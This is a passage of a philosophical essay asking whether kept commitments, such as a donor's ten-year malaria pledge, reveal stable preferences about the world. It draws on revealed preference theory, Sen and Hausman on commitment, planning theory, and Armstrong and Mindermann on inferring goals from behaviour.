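# Do kept commitments, such as charitable giving and long-term plans, reveal stable preferences about the world?

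## What would it mean for a kept commitment to reveal a preference about the world?

A person may keep a commitment faithfully for reasons that have little to do with what it brings about. This can mislead observers, who usually infer what people value when they see them pay promised money to a charity for years or carry out plans that take half a working life. They conclude, for example, that a woman who gives a tenth of her income to fight malaria must want there to be less malaria. Philosophers of action, decision theorists, economists and psychologists have each studied part of this inference from conduct to values.

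Suppose a donor, Ana, has earned $60,000 a year for the past ten years. At the start of that period she pledged a tenth of her income to a malaria charity, and her bank has automatically sent it $500 every month since. Her 120 payments add up to a full year's pay. Ana may care about malaria, as most people who heard this would say, but what would have to be true of her for the payments to show it?

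### Preferences about the world

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. A preference ranks one thing against another, whereas a desire can be for a single thing. Ana may want both less malaria and a new kitchen, but her preference between them determines which she would take if she could have only one. The ranking is subjective because it belongs to somebody, but it need not concern that person's own good. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) gives the example of Abigail, who would rather the Republicans won back the Senate, even though she correctly believes that the result will not affect her interests.

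People usually rank things by what they expect to get from them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. Similarly, an observer who sees Ana part with her $500 still has to find out what she hopes it will do.

Hausman distinguishes between total and partial rankings. A total ranking takes in everything the agent treats as relevant to her choice, including moral scruples, while a partial ranking takes in one consideration, such as her own enjoyment or the benefit to her uncle. If Ana knows that she could cancel the payment and decides to let it run, that is enough to show that she prefers paying in the total sense. It is harder to find out which partial rankings put paying first.

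One of them might be a preference about the world: a ranking of how things turn out that does not depend on the agent's own part in it, her feelings about it or her reputation from it. The word "world" needs care here. Hausman argues that the objects of an economist's idealised preferences must be complete states of the world, and a complete state of the world includes Ana's own deeds and moods. A preference about the world, in the narrower sense, ignores those. Compare three ways in which a year might go in some district:

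- A: ten people die of malaria, and Ana's money bought the bed nets.
- B: ten people die of malaria, and a government grant bought the bed nets.
- C: nine people die of malaria, and a government grant bought the bed nets.

If Ana cares only about how many people die, she is indifferent between A and B and ranks C above both. If she ranks A above B, she also cares about something else. She may have an act-centred preference, which is a preference for doing something oneself, such as giving or keeping one's word, apart from what results. Such a preference is uncomfortable only if it is strong enough to put A above C, since Ana would then accept another person's death for the sake of having paid for the nets. Many people presumably have both kinds of preference, and someone who ranks A above B may still rank C above A.

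### Promises, pledges, resolutions and plans

A commitment is a promise, pledge, resolution or plan that the agent treats as settling what it will do later. These differ mainly in who they are made to.

A promise has a recipient. According to Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, the promisor communicates an intention to undertake an obligation by that very communication. This gives the recipient a claim on the promisor, which the recipient can usually give up to release her. A resolution needs no recipient. Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines it as an intention meant partly to defeat contrary inclinations the agent expects to have. Someone makes a resolution when she decides at noon to work that evening, knowing that by then she will want to do something else. Plans are more ordinary and cover more of life. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*,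 describes them as partial: they settle some practical questions about the future, pose problems about means and rule out some solutions. Ana's plan leaves her $4,500 a month before tax, so she looks at flats she can rent on that.

Pledges are harder to classify. Giving What We Can, an organisation that invites people to give away part of their income, calls a pledge "a promise, or oath" in *How permanent is a giving pledge?*, and elsewhere describes its own as a serious commitment made to yourself and displayed publicly. If a pledge is a promise to oneself, it raises an old puzzle. Hobbes held that nobody can be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), philosophers have traditionally not counted self-promises, pledges and resolutions as proper promises, though several now defend them. Ana's case avoids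 the puzzle because she made her pledge to the charity, which can release her from it. Her pledge, like those that Giving What We Can collects, has no legal force, so fear of being sued cannot explain why she pays.

Holton also distinguishes a smoker's desire to give up smoking from her desire to be resolute, that is, to stick to what she has resolved. She can want to give up soon and still have one more cigarette today, but once her chosen date has come, that cigarette conflicts with her desire to be resolute, even if she picked the date at random. Ana could likewise want fewer deaths from malaria, or want to be someone who does what she said she would do, and these desires could favor different choices. If she could skip June's payment and send $1,000 in July with no loss to anyone at risk, only the desire to keep strictly to her word would make her hesitate.

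Commitments make people's behaviour predictable, as Michael observes in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, and so make others willing to rely on them. That is a large part of a pledge's value to the charity, but it makes the donor's preferences harder for an observer to infer. A commitment can keep someone's conduct steady while her reasons for it change or fade, so Ana's steady payments are weak evidence that her concern has been steady too.

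### Three senses of "stable"

A preference can be stable in that it persists over time, holds across settings, or survives a change in how someone describes the choice.

Economists mostly need preferences to persist only over short periods. Hausman counts stability among the implicit assumptions of their theory of choice, but he means only that preferences stay largely unchanged over the period for which the economist is trying to explain or predict choices. For someone buying a car, that may be the time spent deciding. Calling Ana's preference stable in this sense means claiming that it stayed largely unchanged for ten years, and usually expecting it to continue into the eleventh.

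Stability across settings means that the ranking does not shift with surroundings that should be irrelevant to it. If Ana ranks fewer deaths above a larger household budget when alone at her desk, she should also do so at a fundraising dinner and in a polling booth. Stability under redescription means that her ranking stays the same when the same facts are described in different words. It should not depend on whether her choice is described as "give $500 to the charity" or "go without $500 this month", or on whether she reads that nine in ten patients survive or that one in ten dies.

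Claims of stability in the last two senses are empty if any difference may go into the description of the options, because every change of behaviour is then consistent with some unchanging preference. Hausman discusses a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her preferences look unstable until one describes the options more finely, as tea before a meeting and tea on an ordinary day. Suppose that Ana gives only when colleagues are watching. She has a stable preference for giving while watched, but it is not a preference about the world. The definition of that term limits which differences may count. Ana's ranking may respond to anything that alters how things turn out for people at risk of malaria, but it should stay the same when only her own part, her feelings or her reputation change.

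### Six readings of Ana's conduct

At least six explanations fit what Ana does.

- She wants fewer people to die of malaria. This is a preference about the world, and the charity is her means to it.
- She wants to be the one who helps. The deaths matter to her, but so does the fact that her money prevented some of them.
- She enjoys giving. Economists call the private benefit that a donor gets from the act itself warm glow.
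- She wants to look generous, or to feel that she is. The audience may be her friends, or it may be Ana herself when she thinks about what sort of person she is.
- She wants to keep her word. She said she would pay, and that is reason enough.
- She pays out of habit, or because the payment is automatic. Giving What We Can counts recurring payments made through its platform towards a pledge automatically, so a donor there can build up years of faithful giving after a single decision.

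The wish to keep one's word is an act-centred preference, but Ana may gain nothing from it and may find it a burden. Paying out of habit may involve no current preference at all. The six motives therefore don't divide into one noble motive and five selfish ones.

These explanations can also be true together, and in a real donor several probably would be. Ana might have made the pledge because of malaria and keep it now because she made it. She might enjoy giving only because she believes the nets save lives, in which case bad news about the nets would spoil the pleasure. A single payment of $500 cannot show which explanations are true, because she would make the same payment under any of them. Another 119 payments add very little if nothing in Ana's circumstances changed between them.

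Ana's response to a change does help tell the readings apart. The table shows what we would expect under each reading alone if one thing changed and Ana knew about it. "Better" means the new charity prevents more malaria deaths with the same money, and "full funding" means her own charity has no use for another dollar.

| Why Ana pays | A government funds the charity fully | Nobody else can know of the gift | A better charity appears | The charity releases her from the pledge | The standing order lapses |
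|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants fewer deaths from malaria | Is glad; moves the money to where it still prevents such deaths | Goes on paying | Switches | Goes on paying | Sets it up again |
| She wants to be the one who helps | Is sorry to lose her part; looks for people who still need her money | Goes on paying | Switches if her own gift would do more there | Goes on paying | Sets it up again |
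| She enjoys giving | Goes on while it still feels good | Goes on paying | Gives wherever it feels best | Goes on paying | Sets it up again if she misses the feeling |
| She wants to look or feel generous | Goes on if the gift still seems generous | Stops if she cares only what others think; goes on if she is her own audience | Switches if that would seem more generous | Goes on; a gift she does not owe may seem more generous | Sets it up again if the lapse would trouble her or others would notice |
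| She wants to keep her word | Goes on paying | Goes on paying | Stays with the charity she named | Stops | Sets it up again and pays what she missed |
| Habit, or the payment is automatic | Goes on paying | Goes on paying | Stays | Goes on paying | Stops, perhaps without noticing |

Some of the readings can be identified by a single change in circumstances. If Ana stops when the charity releases her, she was paying because she had given her word. If the standing order lapses and she never renews it, she was paying mostly out of inertia. No single change identifies the wish that fewer people die, which shows instead in a pattern where her money follows the chance to prevent deaths and she gives the same amount despite secrecy, release or a lapse at the bank. Someone who wants to be the one who helps would show nearly the same pattern. Ana's reaction to news that others have made her contribution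 unnecessary can distinguish the two wishes, but a better test is a choice like the one between A and C, where she must give up her part to get a better result.

The predictions also depend on what Ana believes. Hausman insists that preferences lead to choices only together with beliefs, so an economist who infers preferences from choices alone, as in the theory of revealed preference, needs some way to account for beliefs. If Ana expects the government to withdraw its grant next year, she may keep paying purely for the sake of people at risk. If she distrusts the new charity's figures, she may stay with her current charity for the same reason.

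What a kept pledge can reveal also depends on its wording. Ana named one charity, so when a better one appears, she has to choose between keeping her word and doing more about malaria. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*, which more than 11,000 people have taken, commits them to give at least a tenth of their income to whichever organisations they believe can use it most effectively to improve the lives of others. Under that pledge, even someone who wants only to keep her word must switch once she believes another organisation does more good. Giving What We Can even accepts withdrawal by a member who finds a way to do more good than her donations would, such as founding a nonprofit that will take all her money. This is a sensible way to write a pledge, but it makes a scrupulous promise-keeper and someone who simply wants a better world behave alike in exactly the cases that would otherwise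 tell them apart.

Mixed motives also make a kept commitment harder to interpret. Suppose Ana wants fewer deaths and also wants to keep her word, and either wish would be enough to keep her paying. If the charity releases her from her promise and she keeps paying, an observer learns that she could do without the promise, but not that it never moved her. If she stopped, the observer would learn more, namely that her payments had depended on the promise. To test whether her concern about malaria is enough by itself, someone would have to release her, cancel the standing order and hide the gift, all at once. Even then, she might be paying because she enjoys it, and no one can remove that motive.

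## Can behaviour show what an agent values?

Many people would think it perverse to doubt that Ana cares about malaria after she has spent $60,000 on preventing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the principle behind that reaction in his essay *Money: The Unit of Caring* (2009). If a rational person could get more of what she values by moving a dollar from one use to another, she would already have moved it, so her choice to buy one thing and not another at the same price shows which she values more. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who would spend $5 on a burrito cares less about whatever they would not spend $5 on. Similarly, someone who hates spending money on their partner but happily pays $1,000 for a television has shown something about how they value the two.

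He notes that frugal people spend less on everything, so a person's spending on a cause should be compared only with their other spending. He also grants that parting with money hurts and that people sometimes fail to do what they have decided to do, which is called akrasia. But he thinks that someone who is never willing to spend anything on a cause does not care about it.

Yudkowsky is surely right that an act is better evidence of what someone values when it requires a greater sacrifice. But the burrito comparison works only if the person believes that $5 would buy some of the other thing. She might refuse to give $5 to a cancer charity because she expects it to waste the money. A single payment can also buy several things at once. When Ana spends $500 on bed nets, she also keeps a promise and perhaps earns her friends' good opinion, and the amount does not show how much each of these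 matters to her.

### Revealed preference

Economists have a more exact way of getting from choices to preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of utility, which most economists of the time thought nobody could measure. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he wanted to derive the theory of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. A utility function here is just a way of scoring options so that the person always takes the highest-scoring one she can afford.

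Older theories started from what people prefer and worked out what they would choose. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats the preference ordering as only a formal representation of them.

If someone chooses A when she could have had B, economists say her choice directly reveals a preference for A over B. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she never also directly reveals a preference for B over A. If she chooses A over B and B over C, this chain of choices indirectly reveals a preference for A over C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers such chains and allows ties. It requires that if a chain of choices reveals a preference for A over B, she never chooses B when A would have left her with money to spare.

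Suppose Ana gets 60 tokens on Monday and another 60 on Tuesday to divide with a stranger. On Monday, each token is worth $2 to her if she keeps it and $1 to the stranger if she passes it. She keeps 10 and passes 50, so she gets $20 and the stranger gets $50. On Tuesday, each token is worth $1 to her and $2 to the stranger. She keeps 50 and passes 10, so she gets $50 and the stranger gets $20. She gave more on Monday, when giving the stranger $1 cost her $2, than on Tuesday, when it cost her 50 cents.

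On Monday she could have had Tuesday's result by keeping 25 tokens and passing 20, and on Tuesday she could have had Monday's result by keeping 20 and passing 25. Each would have left her with 15 tokens to spare, so her choices violate GARP. No single ranking that places more money for either person above less could have produced both choices. If she had kept 20 tokens and passed 40 on Tuesday, her choices would have been consistent, because the stranger would have got $80, which was out of reach on Monday.

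### Consistent altruists

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave this kind of test to 176 students from economics courses. They adapted the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Each student made eight decisions, or eleven in the last of the five sessions, and divided between 40 and 100 tokens each time. A token was worth one to four points, depending on the decision and who received it, and each point was worth ten cents. Giving the other person a dollar therefore cost the student between 25 cents and $4. The recipients were anonymous. The students knew that the experimenters would pick one decision at random and pay it out, so they had a reason to take every decision seriously.

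Only 18 students violated any of the axioms, and only three did so seriously, as measured by how far the budgets would have to shrink for the inconsistency to disappear. The test was hard to pass by luck. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78% violated the axioms with eight budgets and 95% with eleven. The students also passed more tokens when giving cost less, an average of 3.4 out of 40 when giving a dollar cost them $4 and 14.8 when it cost 25 cents.

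The students differed in how they divided the money. About 23% kept everything every time, 14% always made the two payoffs equal, and 6% always gave the tokens to whichever person would earn more from them. The remaining 57% fitted none of these patterns exactly, so Andreoni and Miller classified them by the closest pattern. In all, 47% of the students came closest to selfishness, 30% to equal division and 22% to maximizing the total payoff.

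The 34 students in the last session also faced some fixed divisions of tokens, where they chose only how much every token would be worth, up to ten cents. Eight of them sometimes chose less than the maximum, mostly when the stranger stood to get more than they did, and so gave up their own money to reduce the stranger's gain. For four of the eight, one well-behaved ranking could still account for all their choices, so spiteful choices can also be consistent.

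Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism is rational, in the sense that a well-behaved ranking could have generated the students' choices. This leaves open what the ranking is about. Their utility functions have two inputs, the student's own money, *s*, and the stranger's, *o*. A student who cares nothing for strangers might still get a glow, *g*(*o*), that grows with every dollar a stranger receives from her. Her utility depends on *s* and *g*(*o*), so it depends on *s* and *o*. Another student who cares directly about the stranger's money could have the same utility function, and the two would then make the same choice on every budget the experimenters could offer. Andreoni and Miller expect choices to shift with factors such as anonymity and the framing of the decision, and think people probably care about more than the final allocation of money.

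Ana's record is even less informative than the students'. If her income and the price of giving stayed the same for ten years, every way of dividing her monthly pay cost the same total, so she never turned down one that would have left her with money to spare. Her choices would therefore have satisfied GARP even if she had given $500 one month, nothing the next and $3,000 the month after. They also satisfy it whether or not she has thought about the standing order since she set it up.

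Ana chooses what to do with her money. She never chooses directly between a world with more malaria and one with less, so an observer can infer which world she prefers only by considering what she thinks her money does.

### Beliefs and descriptions

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He thinks they were right to want a testable theory but wrong to think that this meant avoiding all reference to subjective states. Beck illustrates the problem with a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about Sam's next meal.

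People with different desires can also act the same way because they have no better option, so mistaken beliefs are only part of the difficulty. Beck quotes an example from Francesco Guala in which neither Tony nor Vince contributes to the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony is sorry that the fair will not take place, but he believes that nobody else will give any money. He is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim about people who never spend anything on a cause, because he has a preference about the world but, given what he believes, no reason to contribute.

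Even an observer who knew all of Ana's beliefs would have to decide how to describe her options. Amartya Sen, who has questioned the step from behaviour to preference since *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), gives the example of a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. If the guest's options are described as "an apple" and "nothing", she has violated the weak axiom. But she was being polite, and describing one of her options as "the last apple" makes her consistent, just as a finer description did for the woman who switched from coffee to tea. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

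The same goes for Ana's bank transfer, which is both a donation and a kept promise. Her bank statement shows only the transfer, so an observer must already know something about her motives to tell whether she chose it as a donation or as a way to keep her promise. Sen also divides such motives into sympathy and commitment, but this problem arises even without that distinction.

### Goals and errors

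Hausman's objection leaves in place the assumption that Ana acts fairly sensibly on whatever she wants and believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in programs that learn what people want by watching them, but their result applies to any observer.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by two components. The reward function, *R*, represents the agent's goals by scoring every action in every situation. The planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. All the agent's skill and errors are in the planner. They suppose that the observer already knows the policy, π, perfectly, so further watching cannot help. The observer's task is to find the pair that produced it, where *p*(*R*) = π.

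There are far too many candidates. Whatever reward function one picks, some planner turns it into the observed policy, if only the planner that produces that policy regardless of the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. An obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and found that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

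- The agent has no goals and just does what it does.
- The agent's only goal at each moment is to do exactly what it does, and it always succeeds.
- The agent's only goal at each moment is to avoid doing what it does, and it always fails.

A programmer with a program for the policy could produce any of these by adding a few lines. A realistic account of a human would need much more code, because it would have to specify every bias in detail, including how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate.

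Another rival account is almost exactly as simple as the true one, however complicated the true one is. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any goal what *p* would do with the opposite goal, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If we also reverse the agent's goals, its behaviour stays the same, because −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, and the two minus signs barely lengthen the program. Ana could want fewer people to die of malaria and act sensibly, or she could want more people to die and always act against her own goals. No further payment would count against the second account.

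Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could rig a language to make any favoured pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex than the absurd ones and support this with informal arguments, but the result about the reversed pair does not depend on that conjecture.

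I doubt anyone needs persuading that the reversed Ana is a fantasy.

The first two absurd pairs are harder to dismiss because they exaggerate readings that an observer should take seriously. In one, Ana has no goals and simply pays, which amounts to paying out of habit. In the other, her only goal is to make each payment, so her only preference is act-centred. An observer who relied on simplicity alone would tend to favour these readings, whatever Ana actually wanted.

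Ordinary life has milder versions of the same problem. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches discusses Joe, who generally cares about his health but is more likely to take cake than fruit when the cafeteria displays the cake prominently. He may regret it later in front of the mirror. Perhaps the cake was a lapse from what he really prefers, or perhaps the mirror made him briefly care more about his waistline than he usually does. A list of his lunches would be consistent with both explanations. If Ana had cancelled three payments in her seventh year, an observer would similarly struggle to tell whether her resolve had weakened or she had never cared that much.

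### Replies to the sceptic

Some philosophers still defend revealed preference. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists must refer to beliefs, but only to describe the options. Sam chose a spoonful of wasabi that looked like avocado cream, and an economist who describes the option as avocado cream will not expect Sam to order wasabi. On this view, the preference itself can still be just a pattern in choices. Beck objects that this account still relies on motives without calling them that. Thoma's descriptions include any feature the agent believes an option has, if its presence or absence would change the choice. The obvious explanation for that change is that the agent's motives respond to the feature.

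Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers another objection, that Ana's preference for paying seems unable to explain why she pays if it is just the fact that she pays. Vredenburgh replies that we can explain many separate facts by unifying them under one pattern, without identifying their causes. A single ranking that covered Ana's donations, votes and shopping would explain each of them in this sense. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, assesses the position of other modern defenders, who say that Sen's arguments are harmless because the theory never ruled out motives.

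These may be good defences of economics, since someone who forecasts donations often doesn't need to know why people donate. They are less help with Ana because they rely on a weaker claim. If her preference is only a pattern in what she does, all six readings of her behaviour explain the same preference, and the observer still has to choose between them.

A more useful reply is that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out. Observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations cannot account for this agreement, so people must also share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. An observer might assume, for example, that hardly anyone works against their own purposes for ten years without noticing, or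 that regret usually signals a mistake.

Observers have evidence besides choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons and other unobservable things in physics. If they are right, anything that a preference causes can be evidence of it. An observer can learn from Tony's regret, though not from his failure to contribute, that he wanted the fair to happen. Beck makes a similar case for using what people say about themselves, along with findings from psychology and neuroscience.

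This background knowledge immediately rules out the reversed Ana, but it helps much less in deciding between concern for other people and pleasure in helping them, since both are common and many people have both. People's assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and other work in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

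### Weighing one gift

An observer can at least use background knowledge to decide which acts to look for. Suppose the observer has narrowed the explanations of a man's giving to two. Either he cares what happens to the people he helps, or he wants others to think him generous. The observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of 0.5. The numbers in this example are invented.

The man is at a public fundraiser, where both hypotheses predict that he will give with probability 0.9. He gives. To update, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the gift, then divides by the total. The new probability that he cares about the recipients is

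(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The gift may do a lot of good, but it leaves the observer exactly as uncertain as before.

Later the man gets a chance to give when he believes that nobody will ever know. If he cares about the recipients, the probability that he gives is 0.8, and if he wants to look generous, it is 0.2. He gives, and the observer happens to find out. The probability that he cares about the recipients is now

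(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If he had kept the money, the probability would have fallen to 0.2. A second secret gift would raise it from 0.8 to about 0.94, if he decided afresh and the same probabilities applied. If he had set up a standing order, the second payment would follow from the first on either hypothesis, so the probability would stay at 0.8. Most of Ana's 120 payments likewise follow from an earlier one and add no further evidence.

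The answer also depends on which hypotheses the observer has thought of. Suppose a third hypothesis is that the man enjoys giving, and that a secret gift has probability 0.8 under this hypothesis too. If all three hypotheses start at one third, then after a secret gift the probabilities are 0.44 for concern for the recipients, 0.44 for enjoyment and 0.11 for the wish to look generous. Experiments that compare giving with and without an audience can replace the invented 0.8 and 0.2 with measured rates. But if secret gifts are equally likely under concern and enjoyment, seeing more of them would never help the observer tell the two apart. The observer would need a situation in which someone who wants others to be better off would act differently from someone who enjoys helping them.

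## Does keeping a commitment express a preference or override one?

Suppose Ana's boiler breaks in June and the repair would cost $500, the amount she is due to send to the charity. She sends the money and washes in cold water until July. One observer says she did what she most wanted, since nobody made her pay. Another says she wanted hot water and paid the charity anyway. Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) gives the second kind of answer, and much of the later debate responds to it.

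### Sympathy and commitment

Sen begins with the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that self-interest alone moves every agent, though he did not think this was true of actual people. Revealed preference theory makes the claim true by definition. If Ana's utility is just a number that represents her choices, she maximises her own utility whenever she is consistent, however selfish or selfless she is. Sen calls this "definitional egoism". The first observer's answer may also be true only by definition.

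Sen distinguishes between two motives, sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy when other people's good or bad fortune affects her own welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. If knowing about torture makes someone sick, she feels sympathy. If she feels no worse off, but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she has what Sen calls commitment. Until now, "commitment" has had its ordinary sense, in which Ana's pledge is a commitment whatever moves her to keep it. Sen uses the word for a motive, which Ana may or may not have.

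Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. The reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple for the pleasure of seeing his friend enjoy the large one. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of good manners, while still wanting the large one.

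Sen first defines commitment as a person choosing an act she believes will leave her worse off than an available alternative. Ana's June payment fits this definition if she expects the cold showers to outweigh any satisfaction from giving. Sen then widens the definition to cover people who choose what happens to be best for them, but for another reason. Peacock (2019) explains in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that the test is whether the person would have made the same choice if she had expected it not to be best for her. In an ordinary month, Ana may enjoy giving more than anything else $500 could buy, but she still acts from commitment if she would have paid without that enjoyment.

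Peacock finds a case that the definitions handle badly. Suppose Ana pays in June only because giving cheers her up, although she knows a working boiler would have cheered her up more. Her choice meets the initial definition of commitment because she knowingly chose less welfare than she could have had, but her only aim was to feel better. Peacock concludes that the two motives differ in the person's reason for choosing, not in how much welfare she expects. A committed choice is therefore compatible with any expected effect on her own welfare.

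Commitment in Sen's sense does not always involve a preference about the world. Ana might pay at a cost to herself because fewer people will die, or because she said she would. Both count as commitment, but only the first involves such a preference. Peacock makes a related point about altruism. Someone may care about another person's welfare separately from her own and still help as a means to something else, such as obeying God's commandments. Evidence that Ana paid at her own expense therefore rules out some selfish explanations, but does not show whether she was thinking about malaria.

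### What is left of the dispute

Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, shares Sen's hostility to revealed preference theory but thinks economists need only one concept of preference, because they use preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, to explain what people choose. If Ana's ranking left out her moral scruples, it would put the boiler first in June, and anyone who relied on it would make the wrong prediction. The ranking therefore has to include her scruples. On this view, commitment helps shape preferences, and economists should study how. Preferences also don't have to follow self-interest, as Hausman's example of Abigail showed, so Ana can prefer to pay even if she expects to be worse off.

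Sen would keep the rankings separate. He suggests that people also rank their rankings, and that their moral judgements are partly of this kind. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who prefers lamb but wishes she liked vegetarian food more. She may order the vegetarian dish because of that wish, even though she would still enjoy lamb more. Hausman can describe her as preferring the vegetarian dish, all things considered. Sen objects that this description hides the conflict she had to settle.

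Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify which ranking we mean. Ana's June payment expresses a preference in the total sense if she thought about it and made no mistake. If we rank her options only by how well off she expects to be, the payment overrides that ranking. We need to know more to tell whether it expresses her preference about the world. Suppose she learned in May that another charity would prevent more malaria deaths with her $500, and she paid the first charity only because she had promised to. Then her promise overrode her preference about the world, although paying was still at the top of her total ranking. Sen and Hausman could agree on all of this and still use the word "preference" differently.

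Sen later made a stronger claim, which is harder to explain away. According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, he came to hold that people who act from commitment need not be pursuing their own goals at all, even if those goals include the good of others. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, says that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines a passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat, whose neighbour asks him to pull down the shade so that he can see his screen to play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly, but he pulls down the shade because he thinks it decent to let his neighbour play, not because he has adopted the goal of helping people play silly games.

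The philosopher Philip Pettit doubts that anyone can act intentionally on a goal that is not their own. If the passenger pulls down the shade on purpose, he must want something that doing so achieves, perhaps for his neighbour to be able to do as he likes. Peter and Schmid report that Pettit separates "phenomenal" desires from "non-phenomenal" ones. Roughly, the passenger may feel no desire to sit in the shade but still desire it in the thinner sense of being disposed to bring it about. Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen by pointing to goals that people share. A viola player may follow a tempo she dislikes because the quartet is playing the piece at that tempo. The goal belongs to the quartet, and calling it one of her private goals seems forced.

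Pettit seems right that every intentional act has some aim in the thin sense. But "Ana's aim is to keep her promise" can mean two things that lead to different conduct. Suppose that breaking one promise today would guarantee that she keeps two equally important promises next year. If her goal is to keep as many of her promises as possible, she will break today's promise. If she follows the rule of not breaking promises, she will keep today's and accept the risk of breaking next year's. A theorist could fit the second pattern into a total ranking by giving special weight to a promise broken now, but that would again save the ranking by describing the options more finely, and it would not make Ana someone who compares results.

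This leaves open what her conduct responds to, and Sen did not think choices alone could settle it. He wrote that evidence of commitment must also come from other sources, "including introspection and discussion". The boy's anger about the apple is evidence of this kind.

### Settled questions

People with plans mostly don't weigh their options every month, though Sen and Hausman both describe Ana as though she did. Plans, as Bratman describes them, are useful only if the questions they settle usually stay settled. Ana has limited time to think, and she has signed a lease on the assumption that $500 of her income is already committed. If she treated each payment as a new decision, she would have to reconsider the flat as well.

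Bratman emphasises that people often keep to a plan without deciding to, because their habits about when to reconsider keep the question of stopping from coming up. He thinks it reasonable to judge such habits by how well they serve the person over time, even if a habit sometimes keeps her from noticing a better option. He does not apply this standard to someone who does reconsider. If Ana reconsiders and concludes that she has better reason to stop, he thinks it would be a kind of rule worship to go on merely because sticking to plans usually works out well. Edward McClennen, another philosopher of planning, does not restrict the standard in this way.

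Holton's resolutions have to withstand changes in a person's judgement as well as her desires, because temptation often alters both. The woman who resolved at noon to work that evening may be ready to conclude by eight o'clock that an evening off would do her more good. In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) compares two rules about which intentions to form. The weaker rule forbids an intention that she believes she ought to reconsider and revise when the time comes, while the stronger one forbids any intention that she believes she would rationally revise if she reconsidered it. The stronger rule would exclude many useful resolutions, since at eight o'clock she might find reasonable grounds for taking the evening off. The weaker rule lets her make the resolution, provided that she ought not to reconsider it at eight o'clock.

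For Holton, strength of will is success in persisting with a resolution, and a person can show it by acting against her strongest desire at the time. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe the resulting puzzle, that an act can look rational given someone's beliefs and desires but irrational given his resolution. Bratman's and Holton's accounts also cast doubt on the idea that a kept commitment must express a current preference. Forming a total ranking means comparing the options, and the point of a resolution is to avoid repeating that comparison. Hausman himself treats complete rankings as an idealisation that real people do not achieve. When Ana's July payment goes out without her thinking about it, there may be no July ranking for it to express. The payment is better evidence of what she preferred when she made the plan and of her habit of leaving plans alone.

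### Plans as a guide to true preferences

DesRoches draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same facts. If temptation and distraction make single choices unreliable, perhaps an observer should look at the choices that fit a person's plan. DesRoches proposes that these choices express "values-based preferences" when the plan rests on a value commitment, which he defines as an attitude that gives the person reasons to act, engages her feelings, and stays fairly stable when she reflects on it. His example is Joe from the cafeteria, who now has a settled commitment to his health.

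Joe is about to go in for lunch and knows that the cake will tempt him. DesRoches considers three strategies:

- A myopic Joe plans to take fruit, sees the cake, and takes the cake.
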